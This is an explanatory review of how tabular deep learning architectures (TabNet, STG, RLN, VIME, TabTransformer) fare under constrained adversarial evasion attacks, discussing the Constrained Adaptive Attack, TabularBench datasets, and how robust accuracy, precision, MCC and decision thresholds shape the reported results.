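# How tabular deep learning architectures compare in robustness to constrained adversarial attacks

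## Tabular networks, feature constraints and the attacks used to test them

Tabular data has one row for each item, such as a loan, patient or network connection, and one column, called a feature, for each recorded property. Banks, hospitals and security teams use machine-learning models to classify these rows, and some of those models are now deep neural networks. Like the networks that classify images, they are vulnerable to evasion attacks, which change an input at prediction time so that a trained model misclassifies it. An attacker can change any pixel slightly and still have a valid image, but changing one feature in a table can make the row invalid, because features depend on one another.

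A constrained attack is an evasion attack whose result counts only if it satisfies the feature constraints, which are rules that valid inputs must follow. For example, a phishing detector may take as input a row of numbers computed from a web address, such as the length of the address, the length of the hostname, the number of ampersands and the page rank of the site. An attacker might find that a longer hostname and fewer ampersands would change the detector's verdict from phishing to legitimate, but cannot set those numbers freely. The hostname is part of the address, so it cannot be longer than the address. If "http" occurs in the address at least once, the number of slashes must be above zero. No address can have a 60-character hostname and a total length of 45 characters, so fooling the detector with such a row proves very little.

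Three papers provide most of the evidence on whether some of the many network architectures proposed for tables withstand constrained attacks better than others, and whether architecture matters more than training method. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, NeurIPS 2024) introduced the attack behind most of the scores. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used it to build TabularBench, a benchmark covering more than 200 trained models. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reused models from that benchmark and added two of a newer kind. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy co-wrote all three, so the main results share datasets, constraints and assumptions, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

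### What counts as a valid change

Simonetto and colleagues use four kinds of feature constraint. Immutability constraints cover features an attacker cannot change, which in their credit data are the 19 features the lender controls. Boundaries set a feature's minimum and maximum, which in the credit data are the lowest and highest values in the training set. Type constraints make a feature continuous, discrete or categorical, so that a count stays a whole number. Feature relationships link columns. In the credit data, for instance, a loan's term must be either 36 or 60 months, and a client's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. A relationship can also compare the modified row with the original. In the botnet data, an attacker may add network connections but not remove any, so the count cannot fall.

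Relationships between features are the hardest constraints for an attack to handle. In the authors' survey of earlier tabular attacks, only two handled them, both from *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), an earlier paper by Simonetto and four co-authors. The other attacks handled feature types at most, and some worked only on continuous or only on categorical columns.

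Write x for the original row, δ for the change and Ω for the full set of constraints. The attacker may choose any δ from the set

{δ : ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω}

and succeeds if the model puts x + δ in the wrong class. Here ‖δ‖₂, the L2 norm, is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each feature, add up the squares and take the root. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest distance the attacker may move the row, and its default value is 0.5.

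If every feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.5 can move one feature by half its range, four features by a quarter each, or a hundred features by a twentieth each. Changing a loan's term from 36 months to 60 is a change of 1 by itself, which exceeds the budget. Two rows with n features can be at most √n apart, or about 7.9 for a table with 63 features and 13.6 for one with 186. The same ε is therefore a smaller fraction of the possible distance in a wide table, although a wide table also gives the attacker more columns to spread the change over.

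The paper uses the L2 norm because it is well established and suits both numerical and categorical features. It acknowledges that researchers had not checked any of the proposed measures of imperceptibility for tabular data against human judgement. Calling a change "small" is therefore a mathematical convention and does not show that a loan officer would overlook it.

### What the attacker knows

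The attacks assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has full access to the model. Djilani and colleagues call this the worst case and state explicitly that the adversary can use the network's weights and any reference data the network consults when it predicts. The attack in the 2024 papers takes the model's weights, loss function and output probabilities as inputs, together with the complete list of constraints. The attacker changes only the row being classified and leaves the training data untouched.

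Real attackers will often know less than the attacker in this test. Simonetto and colleagues motivate the benchmark with an adversary who may not know which features a bank computes internally, or how features relate to each other, and whose invalid rows a monitoring system would quarantine. Their test gives the attacker all of that information. A network that fails it might still withstand a loan applicant who sees only a web form, so a poor score is better read as a sign of an exploitable weakness than as a forecast of how often attacks will succeed in practice.

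The researchers also alter only rows from each dataset's critical class, the class an attacker wants to escape. These rows represent phishing addresses, botnet traffic, malware, rejected loans, and intensive-care patients who did not survive. Attacking only this class makes sense for phishing, since nobody gains by getting an honest page flagged. It is less clear who would attack the intensive-care data, so those results are probably best taken as a stress test.

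### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines two older ideas by running a fast gradient-based attack, then a slow one that searches by trial and selection.

The fast part is Constrained Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent (CAPGD). Ordinary projected gradient descent, a standard attack on image classifiers, calculates how the model's loss responds to each feature, shifts the input in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. CAPGD does the same with a modified loss:

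L(x) = ℓ(h(x), y) − Σᵢ penalty(x, ωᵢ)

The term ℓ(h(x), y) is the model's usual loss when its output is h(x) and the correct class is y, so raising it pushes the row towards misclassification. Each penalty is zero when the row satisfies constraint ωᵢ and grows with the size of the violation. For the credit rule above, the penalty is

min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

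An "or" between rules becomes a minimum, and an "and" becomes a sum. A row with a term of 48 months, 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total would get a penalty of 12 for the impossible term and 2 for the surplus accounts, for a total of 14. Because CAPGD subtracts the penalties, it cannot raise its objective just by producing invalid rows.

After each gradient step, CAPGD projects the row back to within ε of the original. It then repairs equality constraints, which gradient steps almost never satisfy exactly. If one column must equal the ratio of two others, the repair calculates the ratio and overwrites the column with it. The repair does not check every relationship and can push a row beyond ε. The next projection corrects the distance, and a final check discards any row that breaks a constraint, lies beyond ε or fails to fool the model. The step size starts at 2ε and is halved when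 the loss stops improving. CAPGD runs from two starting points, the original row and a random point within ε of it.

With these refinements, CAPGD found valid adversarial versions of 6,597 original rows on which two earlier gradient attacks failed, counted across Simonetto and colleagues' datasets and networks. One earlier attack succeeded on 132 rows and the other on 3, and CAPGD succeeded on all of those too. Anyone testing with the older methods would have judged the same networks to be far safer than they are.

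MOEVA, the slow part, needs no gradients, so it also works against decision trees. It is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered copies of a row, breeds new variants from them and selects the best. It selects for three objectives at once: a low predicted probability for the correct class, a short distance from the original row and a small total penalty. By default it runs for 100 generations, with 100 offspring in each and 200 survivors to breed from.

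CAA first sets aside the rows that the model already gets wrong. It runs CAPGD for 10 iterations on the rest, and then runs MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. The model's robust accuracy is the share of critical-class rows that it still classifies correctly after both attacks. Running CAPGD first saves time, since it took between 1 and 9 seconds for each pairing of network and dataset in the 2024 experiments, while MOEVA on its own took between 48 and 165. Each attack also succeeds on rows where the other fails. In a comparison that included BF*, an older search attack, CAPGD was the only one to succeed on 477 rows and MOEVA the only one on 953. On the botnet data, CAPGD never fooled any of the five networks, so all of CAA's successes there came from MOEVA's genetic search.

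CAA gave the lowest robust accuracy, or tied for the lowest, in 19 of the 20 pairings. In the other, BF* gave a robust accuracy 0.6 percentage points lower than CAA's. Djilani and colleagues kept CAA in 2025, saying that it subsumed the other available attacks and came with curated datasets and constraints. They also considered CaFA, a rival attack that mines constraints from the data automatically, but found that it could not handle as many constraints as these datasets have.

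A low robust accuracy is therefore stronger evidence than a high one, because the altered rows that fooled the model exist and anyone can check them. A high robust accuracy means only that two particular searches found few such rows at their default settings, and a longer search can sometimes change the result.

### The five datasets

For TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues searched extensively for public datasets from real applications with two meaningful classes and known relationships between features, and found five.

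| Dataset | Domain | Rows | Features | Constraints | Class balance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | Botnet detection | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 99.3 / 0.7 |
| LCLD | Credit scoring | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 80 / 20 |
| Malware | Malware detection | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | 45.5 / 54.5 |
| URL | Phishing detection | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50 / 50 |
| WIDS | Survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 91.4 / 8.6 |

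The benchmark paper is inconsistent about some feature and constraint counts. It gives LCLD 28 features and 9 constraints in its main text but 47 features and 10 constraints in its appendix, and it gives WIDS 31 constraints in one place and 30 in the other. Part of the LCLD difference may come from one-hot encoding, which replaces a categorical column with one column per category, because the appendix counts the 47 features after that step. These discrepancies don't change any scores, but they would matter to someone rebuilding the test from the text alone.

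Every row in LCLD is a loan that the company Lending Club granted, and the label records whether the borrower repaid it or the lender wrote it off. The papers call these accepted and rejected credit requests, so a "rejected loan" in these results is one that the lender wrote off and the model should have turned down.

Botnet traffic makes up only 0.74% of CTU's nearly 200,000 rows. The test set holds about 55,000 rows, so only roughly 400 can be attacked, and each counts for about a quarter of a percentage point in the results. The newer models that Djilani and colleagues tested accept at most 500 features, which rules out CTU and Malware, so the 2025 results cover only URL, LCLD and WIDS.

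### The models, and why clean accuracy does not separate them

The 2024 papers compare five networks that all performed strongly in Borisov and colleagues' 2021 survey of deep learning for tabular data. Later work and reference baselines add four more models.

- TabTransformer is a transformer for tables that Huang and colleagues published in 2020.
- TabNet, by Arik and Pfister, also belongs to the transformer family in the benchmark's classification.
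- RLN stands for Regularization Learning Networks, which Shavitt and Segal introduced in 2018.
- STG stands for Stochastic Gates, a 2020 design by Yamada and colleagues.
- VIME, by Yoon and colleagues, also dates from 2020 and relies on self-supervised learning.
- TabPFNv2 and TabICL are tabular foundation models, meaning transformers pretrained on synthetic tables that predict from labelled example rows given as context.
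- XGBoost and random forests are ensembles of decision trees, and serve as the conventional point of comparison.

Before 2024, benchmarks ranked tabular models on criteria other than adversarial robustness. The survey by Borisov and colleagues compared them on clean, unaltered data. TableShift, a 2023 benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, measured their performance when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. *TabReD* (2024), which also didn't test adversarial attacks, reports that methods rank differently on clean data when the data are split by time, so that models train on older rows and are tested on newer ones, rather than randomly, as is common in academic work. The LCLD data in TabularBench use a random split.

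Performance on clean data gives a developer almost no reason to prefer one of the five networks. Simonetto and colleagues report it as AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen row of the critical class above a randomly chosen row of the other class. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On LCLD the five networks score between 0.709 and 0.722, and XGBoost scores 0.723. The networks range from 0.973 to 0.986 on URL, from 0.865 to 0.874 on WIDS and from 0.989 to 0.994 on Malware. The widest gap, on CTU, is less than 0.02, from 0.979 to 0.996. XGBoost scores higher than all five networks on every dataset except CTU, where TabNet beats it by 0.002. Each network was tuned to maximise AUC in cross-validation, with no reward for resisting attack, so some of this closeness is to be expected.

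## What robust accuracy measures in these comparisons

Robust accuracy is a form of recall, the share of a class that a model correctly identifies. Djilani and colleagues state that their version is equivalent to recall on a binary task. False alarms do not lower recall, so a model can score higher simply by flagging more rows.

### How the score counts rows

Suppose a test set has N critical-class rows. The model classifies C of them correctly before the attack, and the attack then fools it on F of those C. The two headline figures are

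clean recall = C / N

robust accuracy = (C − F) / N

Both figures exclude rows from the other class and count rows that the model gets wrong before the attack as errors. If the attack returns a row that breaks a constraint, Simonetto and colleagues count the original as correctly classified. TabNet with standard training misses 66 of every 1,000 phishing addresses before any attack. CAA fools it on another 824, leaving 110 correctly classified, a robust accuracy of 11.0%.

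In the benchmark's tables, "ID accuracy" (in-distribution accuracy) means recall on clean data, not overall accuracy. After adversarial training on the LCLD credit data, TabNet predicts that every borrower will repay. Its "ID accuracy" is therefore 0.0%, but it classifies 79.9% of all loans correctly because about 80% of borrowers did repay.

Other researchers use "robust accuracy" for different quantities. *Amulet* (2025), a library for testing defences, computes it over the whole perturbed dataset, so both classes count. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports accuracy only on rows that satisfy the constraints. If a model correctly classifies 100 critical rows, and an attack turns 40 of them into valid rows that fool it and 30 into invalid rows, counting the invalid rows as correct gives a robust accuracy of 60%, while leaving them out gives 30 out of 70, or 43%.

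Counting invalid results as correct also credits the model when the attack fails to produce a valid row. This would be a serious flaw with an attack that ignored the constraints. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Lending Club loans. An unconstrained attack left an average of 3.7 successful rows once invalid rows were discarded. With the same budget, an attack that repaired each row as it went and changed only features a borrower can influence produced 2,832.3. CAA also works towards valid rows during the attack, so this counting rule probably distorts its scores much less.

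### Perfect scores from useless models

A model that labels every possible row as critical has a clean recall and a robust accuracy of 100%, since no change to a row can alter its label. Some models in TabularBench behave almost exactly like this. One is TabNet on the intensive-care data (WIDS), with adversarial training and synthetic rows from a generator called CTGAN. Simonetto and colleagues list its recall and robust accuracy as 1.000, but its precision, the share of flagged rows that really are critical, is 0.090. About 9% of the patients died, so flagging every patient would give the same precision.

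The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) exposes such a model because it uses all four outcomes: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), with the critical class as positive.

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect model scores 1, and a model whose labels have no relation to the truth scores about 0. If a model gives every example the same label, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. TabNet scores 0.000 on WIDS here.

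AUC would not have revealed TabNet's collapse. The collapsed model has an AUC of 0.863, against 0.870 for the usable version with standard training, so it still ranks patients by risk almost as well, but all its scores are on the same side of the cut-off. Some other collapsed models have also lost the ability to rank. VIME on WIDS with CTGAN data has an AUC of 0.482, slightly worse than guessing, and a robust accuracy of 100%.

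A model can also label every test row as critical and still have low robust accuracy, because an attack can alter rows so that the model gives them the other label. With adversarial training and Cutmix, a method that mixes real rows, TabNet has a recall of 1.000 on WIDS but a robust accuracy of 37.4%.

Sorting models by robust accuracy can put the least usable ones first. A 2024 screenshot of the TabularBench leaderboard shows the STG models for botnet detection sorted this way. The top model has a robust accuracy of 98.3% but a precision of 0.013. On a test set of 55,000 rows, it would catch about 400 botnet rows and raise about 31,000 false alarms. Several models further down have a robust accuracy of 95.3% and a precision of 0.982, so each would catch about 388 botnet rows and raise about 7 false alarms. The leaderboard also shows precision and MCC, so a careful reader could spot the problem.

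### How a shifted threshold misleads in both directions

Most of these cases come down to the decision threshold. Let s(x) be the probability a model gives to the critical class for row x, and let m(x) be the lowest probability that any permitted change to the row can produce. With a threshold t,

clean recall = share of critical rows with s(x) ≥ t

robust accuracy = share of critical rows with m(x) ≥ t

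CAA only estimates m(x), but the same reasoning applies. Lowering the threshold t can raise both shares but never lower them, and it also flags more harmless rows. For example, if a phishing address scores 0.8 and an attacker can reduce that to 0.4, the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.3, although the network is the same. At 0.9, the model misses the address even before the attack.

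The networks in these papers choose whichever class has the higher score, which amounts to a threshold of one half. AUC, the tuning metric, does not depend on the threshold, so the procedure does not ensure that two networks, or two versions of one network, have similar false alarm rates.

TabNet's results on the phishing data show how this can make a model look more robust than it is. Adversarial training raises its robust accuracy from 11.0% to 91.8%, the highest of the five architectures when trained without synthetic data. But its precision falls from 0.954 to 0.626 and its overall accuracy from 0.946 to 0.700. Because the dataset has equal numbers of phishing and legitimate addresses, these figures imply that TabNet flagged about 4.5% of legitimate addresses as phishing before adversarial training and 59% after it. TabNet may well have become harder to fool, but the published score can't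 separate that improvement from the effect of flagging far more legitimate addresses.

STG shows the same pattern in smaller steps. The table lists six of its fourteen versions on the phishing data. The false-positive rate (the share of legitimate addresses flagged) is calculated from the published recall and accuracy.

| Training of STG | Synthetic data | False-positive rate (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
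|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | TableGAN | 6 | 46.9 |
| Standard | None | 9 | 58.0 |
| Standard | GOGGLE | 13 | 74.5 |
| Adversarial | WGAN | 15 | 81.2 |
| Adversarial | GOGGLE | 18 | 85.6 |
| Adversarial | None | 22 | 90.0 |

Most of the other versions fall close to the same line. This is only a correlation, and a shifted threshold can't explain every gain. RLN's false-positive rate on the same data rises from about 6% to 9% with adversarial training, while its robust accuracy rises from 10.8% to 56.2%. Such a small increase in false positives is unlikely to explain a gain of 45 percentage points.

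The threshold can also make a model look less robust than it is. On LCLD, STG's robust accuracy falls from 53.6% to 12.1% after adversarial training, mainly because its clean recall falls from 66.4% to 15.6%. The network flagged about 42% of all loans before adversarial training and about 8% afterwards. It now misses most bad loans even without an attack, but CAA fools it on a similar fraction of the bad loans it catches as before.

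When Djilani and colleagues attacked these models again, they found nearly the same numbers, with a clean recall of 16.7% and a robust accuracy of 13.4% after adversarial training. They cite the 13.4% as a case of a specialised network underperforming, in contrast to their defended foundation models. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 81.5% as the robust accuracy of adversarially trained STG on LCLD. That figure is probably for a version that also used CTGAN data, since TabularBench lists 81.2% for that version. The CTGAN version flags about 63% of all loans with a precision of 0.266, compared with 0.20 if it flagged every loan. The same architecture can therefore look weak or strong on the same data, depending on where the threshold fell.

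### What retention and a Matthews filter still miss

Retention is the share of initially correct rows that remain correct after the attack. It equals robust accuracy divided by clean recall, or (C − F) / C in the notation above. For STG on LCLD, retention falls only from 0.81 to 0.78, so the apparent collapse in robustness is misleading. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar metric called Attack Deterioration, the relative drop from clean to adversarial accuracy. This is 1 minus retention, except that it is computed over all classes.

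| Model | Clean recall (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Retention | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet, URL, standard | 93.4 | 11.0 | 0.12 | 0.954 | 0.892 |
| TabNet, URL, adversarial | 99.5 | 91.8 | 0.92 | 0.626 | 0.495 |
| TabNet, WIDS, adversarial with CTGAN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| STG, LCLD, standard | 66.4 | 53.6 | 0.81 | 0.317 | 0.245 |
| STG, LCLD, adversarial | 15.6 | 12.1 | 0.78 | 0.432 | 0.170 |

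(TabularBench lists clean recall in two places with small differences, such as 15.6% and 17.2% for the last model. The table uses the figures published beside the attack results.)

Retention also depends on the threshold. A model that labels every example critical has a retention of 1, and retention is undefined for a model that labels none critical, because C is zero. TabNet's rise from 0.12 to 0.92 on the phishing data therefore includes any effect of the lower threshold. Even the comparison for STG uses different rows before and after adversarial training, since afterward the model catches only the loans it scores as riskiest.

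A filter on MCC removes collapsed models but not partly shifted ones. A minimum of 0.05 would remove TabNet on WIDS but keep the STG botnet detector, which has an MCC of 0.072 and raises 31,000 false alarms. MCC also varies too much between datasets for a single stricter minimum to suit them all. No credit model on LCLD scores above 0.262, while most models on the phishing data score above 0.7, so a minimum of 0.5 would exclude every credit model, as well as TabNet on the phishing data at 0.495. Comparing each model's MCC with that of its standard-trained version works better. This would show TabNet's fall from 0.892 to 0.495, but not what its robust accuracy would be at the standard-trained version's false-positive rate.

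Retention also casts doubt on one of the benchmark's general findings. Simonetto and colleagues report that clean and robust performance become correlated after adversarial training, with the coefficient on LCLD rising from 0.15 to 0.76. Part of this correlation probably follows from the definition of robust accuracy, which is clean recall multiplied by retention. If adversarial training brings retention close to 1 for most models, their robust accuracy will be close to their clean recall, even where recall varies only because the threshold does.

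### Collapsed models in TabularBench

Simonetto and colleagues leave collapsed models, which they describe as few, out of the figures in their main text and report them in the appendix. If collapse means an MCC below 0.05, 42 of the 270 models in the appendix collapsed, and 33 of those are TabNets. Twenty of the 42 have a robust accuracy of 94% or more and 18 have one below 3%, so most would appear near the top or bottom of an unfiltered ranking. The main results table still includes three of them, the adversarially trained TabNets on CTU, LCLD and WIDS.

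The researchers looked for the cause of one collapse, which involved synthetic LCLD data from a generator called WGAN. They compared its rows with rows from TableGAN and CTGAN, which they considered healthy. Plots of the main features and labels showed nothing unusual about WGAN, and three kinds of statistical test found no pattern specific to it. A classifier trained to tell WGAN rows from TableGAN rows did no better than chance, and an out-of-distribution detector couldn't separate them either. The researchers concluded that no evident property of the generated rows caused the collapse, and left it unexplained.

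The paper's tables suggest that the network, rather than the synthetic data, may be the cause. All 13 collapsed models on LCLD are TabNets, including those trained with CTGAN and TableGAN data and one trained adversarially with no synthetic data. The other four architectures, trained on the same WGAN rows, keep an MCC between 0.214 and 0.248, which is normal for this dataset.

### Better ways to report robustness

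Attacking both classes would expose a model that gives every input the same label, because it would score 100% on one class and 0% on the other. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports attacks on both classes for two malware detectors. Some attack tools got 84% to 97% of their altered harmless files classified as malware, while others worked better in the opposite direction, getting 90% to 93% of altered malware classified as harmless. Silva and colleagues publish a full confusion matrix under attack. In one test of a tree-based intrusion detector, the predicted label changed to harmless for 59 of 737 rows of attack traffic and to attack traffic for 14 of 263 harmless rows.

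Another option is to set every model's threshold to give the same false-positive rate before attacking it. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests defences at three fixed false-positive rates, and notes that whether a sample gets past the detector depends on the threshold. When the rate is fixed, any accuracy a defence loses on unaltered samples appears as lower malware detection. One defence in the paper cut an attack's success to 3.2%, but detection of unaltered malware fell by 32% to 44%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) describes a trade-off on harmless apps instead. The most robust of eight Android malware defences was only marginally ahead of the second and was less accurate on those apps.

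Zeng and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds. They also report the number of valid successful attacks. On Lending Club data, a random ordering would score about 0.20. Their plain neural network scores 0.308 on clean data and 0.105 under attack, and adversarial training raises the score under attack to 0.316. Shifting the threshold cannot produce that gain, so it is better evidence for adversarial training than a rise in recall. The evidence is still narrow, because the attack was CAPGD alone and the study includes none of the five TabularBench architectures.

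*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, reports both the attack's success rate and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the recalls on each class. Adversarial training cut the success rate from 0.56 to 0.25 while balanced accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.82. This makes it less likely that the success rate fell simply because the models raised more alarms, although the retrained models also had an extra "adversarial" label.

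Comparing models at equal false-positive rates would matter for the foundation models too. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) finds that TabPFN's balanced accuracy peaks when the threshold is about equal to the rare class's share of the data, which on LCLD would be 0.2 rather than 0.5. In the tests by Djilani and colleagues, the two foundation models catch just under 60% of bad loans before any attack and the five networks catch 66% to 70%, though their MCCs are nearly identical. Some of the gap in robust accuracy between the foundation models and the networks could therefore come from the threshold.

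None of these studies re-scores the TabularBench networks at equal false-positive rates. Doing so would take little computing, since the trained models are public and CAA takes only minutes per model.

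## How five architectures fare without any defence

With standard training, which uses only unaltered rows, the five networks in the 2024 papers perform similarly on clean data but very differently under attack. On the LCLD credit data, STG still detects 53.6% of bad loans after the attack, while RLN detects none. The networks' designers mostly aimed for accuracy and feature selection, so any resistance to evasion attacks is probably a side effect of how the networks process a row.

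### What each network does with a row

A linear model shows what to look for. Suppose a model gives a row the score w·x, the sum of each feature times its weight, and flags the row if the score is high enough. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can lower the score by at most

ε · ‖w_A‖₂

where w_A contains only the weights on features the attacker may change. If there are two such features, with weights of 3 and 4, then ‖w_A‖₂ is 5 and a budget of 0.5 can lower the score by 2.5. Constraints between features can only reduce that figure. A deep network has no single set of weights, but for small changes its gradient at a given row plays roughly the same role. A design should therefore help if it makes the output depend less on the features an attacker can change. Depending on fewer features overall is not enough.

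**TabTransformer**, by Huang and colleagues, treats categorical and numerical columns differently. It turns each category into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Self-attention layers then adjust each embedding according to the other categories in the row, so the same type of home ownership can count differently for different kinds of loan. Numerical columns skip these layers and join the adjusted embeddings as input to an ordinary network. Huang and colleagues claim that the embeddings make the model more robust to noisy inputs, but the attacks here may never change them. Simonetto and colleagues one-hot encode the categories in the credit data, so switching a loan from one category to another changes two columns by 1 each. If the attack measures distance over those columns, the switch covers a distance of √2, or about 1.41, which is nearly three times the usual budget.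 An attacker could then change only the numerical columns, which bypass attention.

**TabNet**, by Arik and Pfister, processes a row in several steps. At each step it computes a mask that assigns a weight to every feature, and multiplies the features by their weights before processing them. It then combines the outputs of all the steps into a decision. The mask depends on the row, so TabNet can use different features for different loans. An attacker who changes a feature therefore changes its value and may also change the mask, which affects how much the network uses the other features.

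**RLN**, by Shavitt and Segal, takes in all the features and changes how the network learns its weights. Ordinary regularisation adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss, with one coefficient for the whole network. RLN gives every weight its own coefficient. In simplified form, the training loss becomes

ℓ(h(x), y) + Σᵢ cᵢ·|wᵢ|

where wᵢ is a weight and cᵢ is the strength of the penalty on it. Nobody could tune thousands of coefficients by hand, so RLN learns them during training by minimising what its designers call a counterfactual loss, which estimates how the loss would have changed had a coefficient been different. The result is a very sparse network, with most weights close to zero. Shavitt and Segal wanted to lower the network's sensitivity, and in the linear model smaller weights do lower ‖w_A‖₂. But sparsity can also concentrate the decision in a few large weights, and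 if those sit on features that an attacker can change, the attack becomes easier.

(Anyone rebuilding RLN from the benchmark papers should know that their list of tuned settings seems to swap two rows. It gives RLN a number of attention heads, which only TabTransformer would need, and gives TabTransformer the settings for a weight penalty.)

**STG** puts a gate on each input feature, before the first layer of an otherwise ordinary network. Yamada and colleagues describe it in *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018). During training, the gate on feature d is

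z_d = max(0, min(1, μ_d + n_d))

where μ_d is a learned number and n_d is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The network receives each feature multiplied by its gate. At 1 the feature passes unchanged, and at 0 it disappears. To close the gates on unhelpful features, training adds the penalty

λ · Σ_d Φ(μ_d / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(μ_d / σ) is the probability that the gate is at least partly open, and the sum is the expected number of features in use. Every μ_d starts at 0.5, so with σ = 0.5 each gate initially has an 84% chance of being open. If training lowers μ_d to −0.5, that chance falls to 16%.

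After training, Yamada and colleagues drop the noise and fix the gate at max(0, min(1, μ_d)). The gate in the example would be fully closed for every row. Unlike in TabNet, no change to a row can reopen a closed STG gate. In the linear model, closing a gate removes that feature's weight from w_A. A half-open gate guarantees much less, because later layers can cancel it by doubling their weights.

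VIME, the fifth network, relies on a self-supervised encoder.

### Clean recall and robust accuracy

The table gives Simonetto and colleagues' results for standard training with a budget of 0.5. MOEVA's scores come from running it alone on every row, and retention is based on the CAA score.

| Dataset | Network | Clean recall (%) | CAPGD (%) | MOEVA (%) | CAA (%) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
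| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 0.10 |
| URL | TabNet | 93.4 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 0.12 |
| URL | RLN | 94.4 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 10.8 | 0.11 |
| URL | STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 0.62 |
| URL | VIME | 92.5 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 0.54 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 0.11 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| LCLD | RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
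| LCLD | STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 0.81 |
| LCLD | VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 0.04 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 1.00 |
| CTU | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| CTU | RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 0.96 |
| CTU | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 1.00 |
| CTU | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 0.43 |
| WIDS | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 0.61 |
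| WIDS | TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 0.07 |
| WIDS | RLN | 77.5 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 0.79 |
| WIDS | STG | 77.6 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 0.82 |
| WIDS | VIME | 72.3 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 50.3 | 0.70 |

STG has the highest robust accuracy on all four datasets, tied with TabTransformer on CTU. It leads the next network by 46 percentage points on LCLD, VIME by 8.5 points on URL, and RLN by only 2.9 points on WIDS. Each score comes from a single trained model attacked with five random seeds, so the spread in scores reflects variation in the attack but not in training. A different training run could plausibly reverse the order on WIDS, but a reversal on LCLD would be much more surprising.

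TabNet is the least robust of the five architectures on CTU and WIDS, and nearly the least robust on LCLD. RLN is the least robust on LCLD, where the attack still defeats it completely with half the budget, but the second most robust on WIDS. This suggests that its learned penalties do not reliably reduce sensitivity. TabTransformer is the least robust on URL and ties for the most robust on CTU.

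RLN's 94.0% on CTU also overstates its robustness. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled MOEVA's search from 100 to 200 generations, the figure fell to 24.1%, and with 1,000 generations it fell to 0.0%. VIME fell from 40.8% to 0.2%, while STG and TabTransformer stayed at 95.3% and 95.1%. The default attack had stopped too early on RLN, so anyone comparing the networks only at the default setting would have counted three robust botnet detectors instead of two.

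In the main table of TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues give STG a robust accuracy of 50.3% on WIDS, which would put it behind RLN instead of first. The same paper's appendix and the earlier paper on CAA both give 63.8%, and Djilani and colleagues measured 63.6% when they attacked the model again in 2025. The 50.3% is most likely a copying error, since VIME has the same score on WIDS in the main table.

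Djilani and colleagues' other scores for the five networks on URL, LCLD and WIDS are all within 2.4 points of the 2024 scores. STG again ranks first on each dataset, and the order changes only on URL, where RLN and TabNet have nearly equal scores and swap places. This confirms the attack results but doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs, because the trained models were the same.

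### Why the malware data separate nobody

Every architecture appears robust on malware, the fifth dataset in TabularBench. No network loses more than 2 points under CAA, and Simonetto and colleagues call all of their classifiers for this dataset completely robust.

| Network, standard training on Malware | Clean recall (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| TabNet | 99.0 | 97.0 |
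| RLN | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| STG | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| VIME | 95.0 | 95.0 |

TabNet ranks first in the table and STG last, the reverse of the usual order. This ranking mostly reflects clean recall, since the attack had little effect. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the difficulty of attacking to the dataset's 24,222 features, most of which appear in each constraint. An attack that changes one feature may have to adjust thousands of others to keep the row valid.

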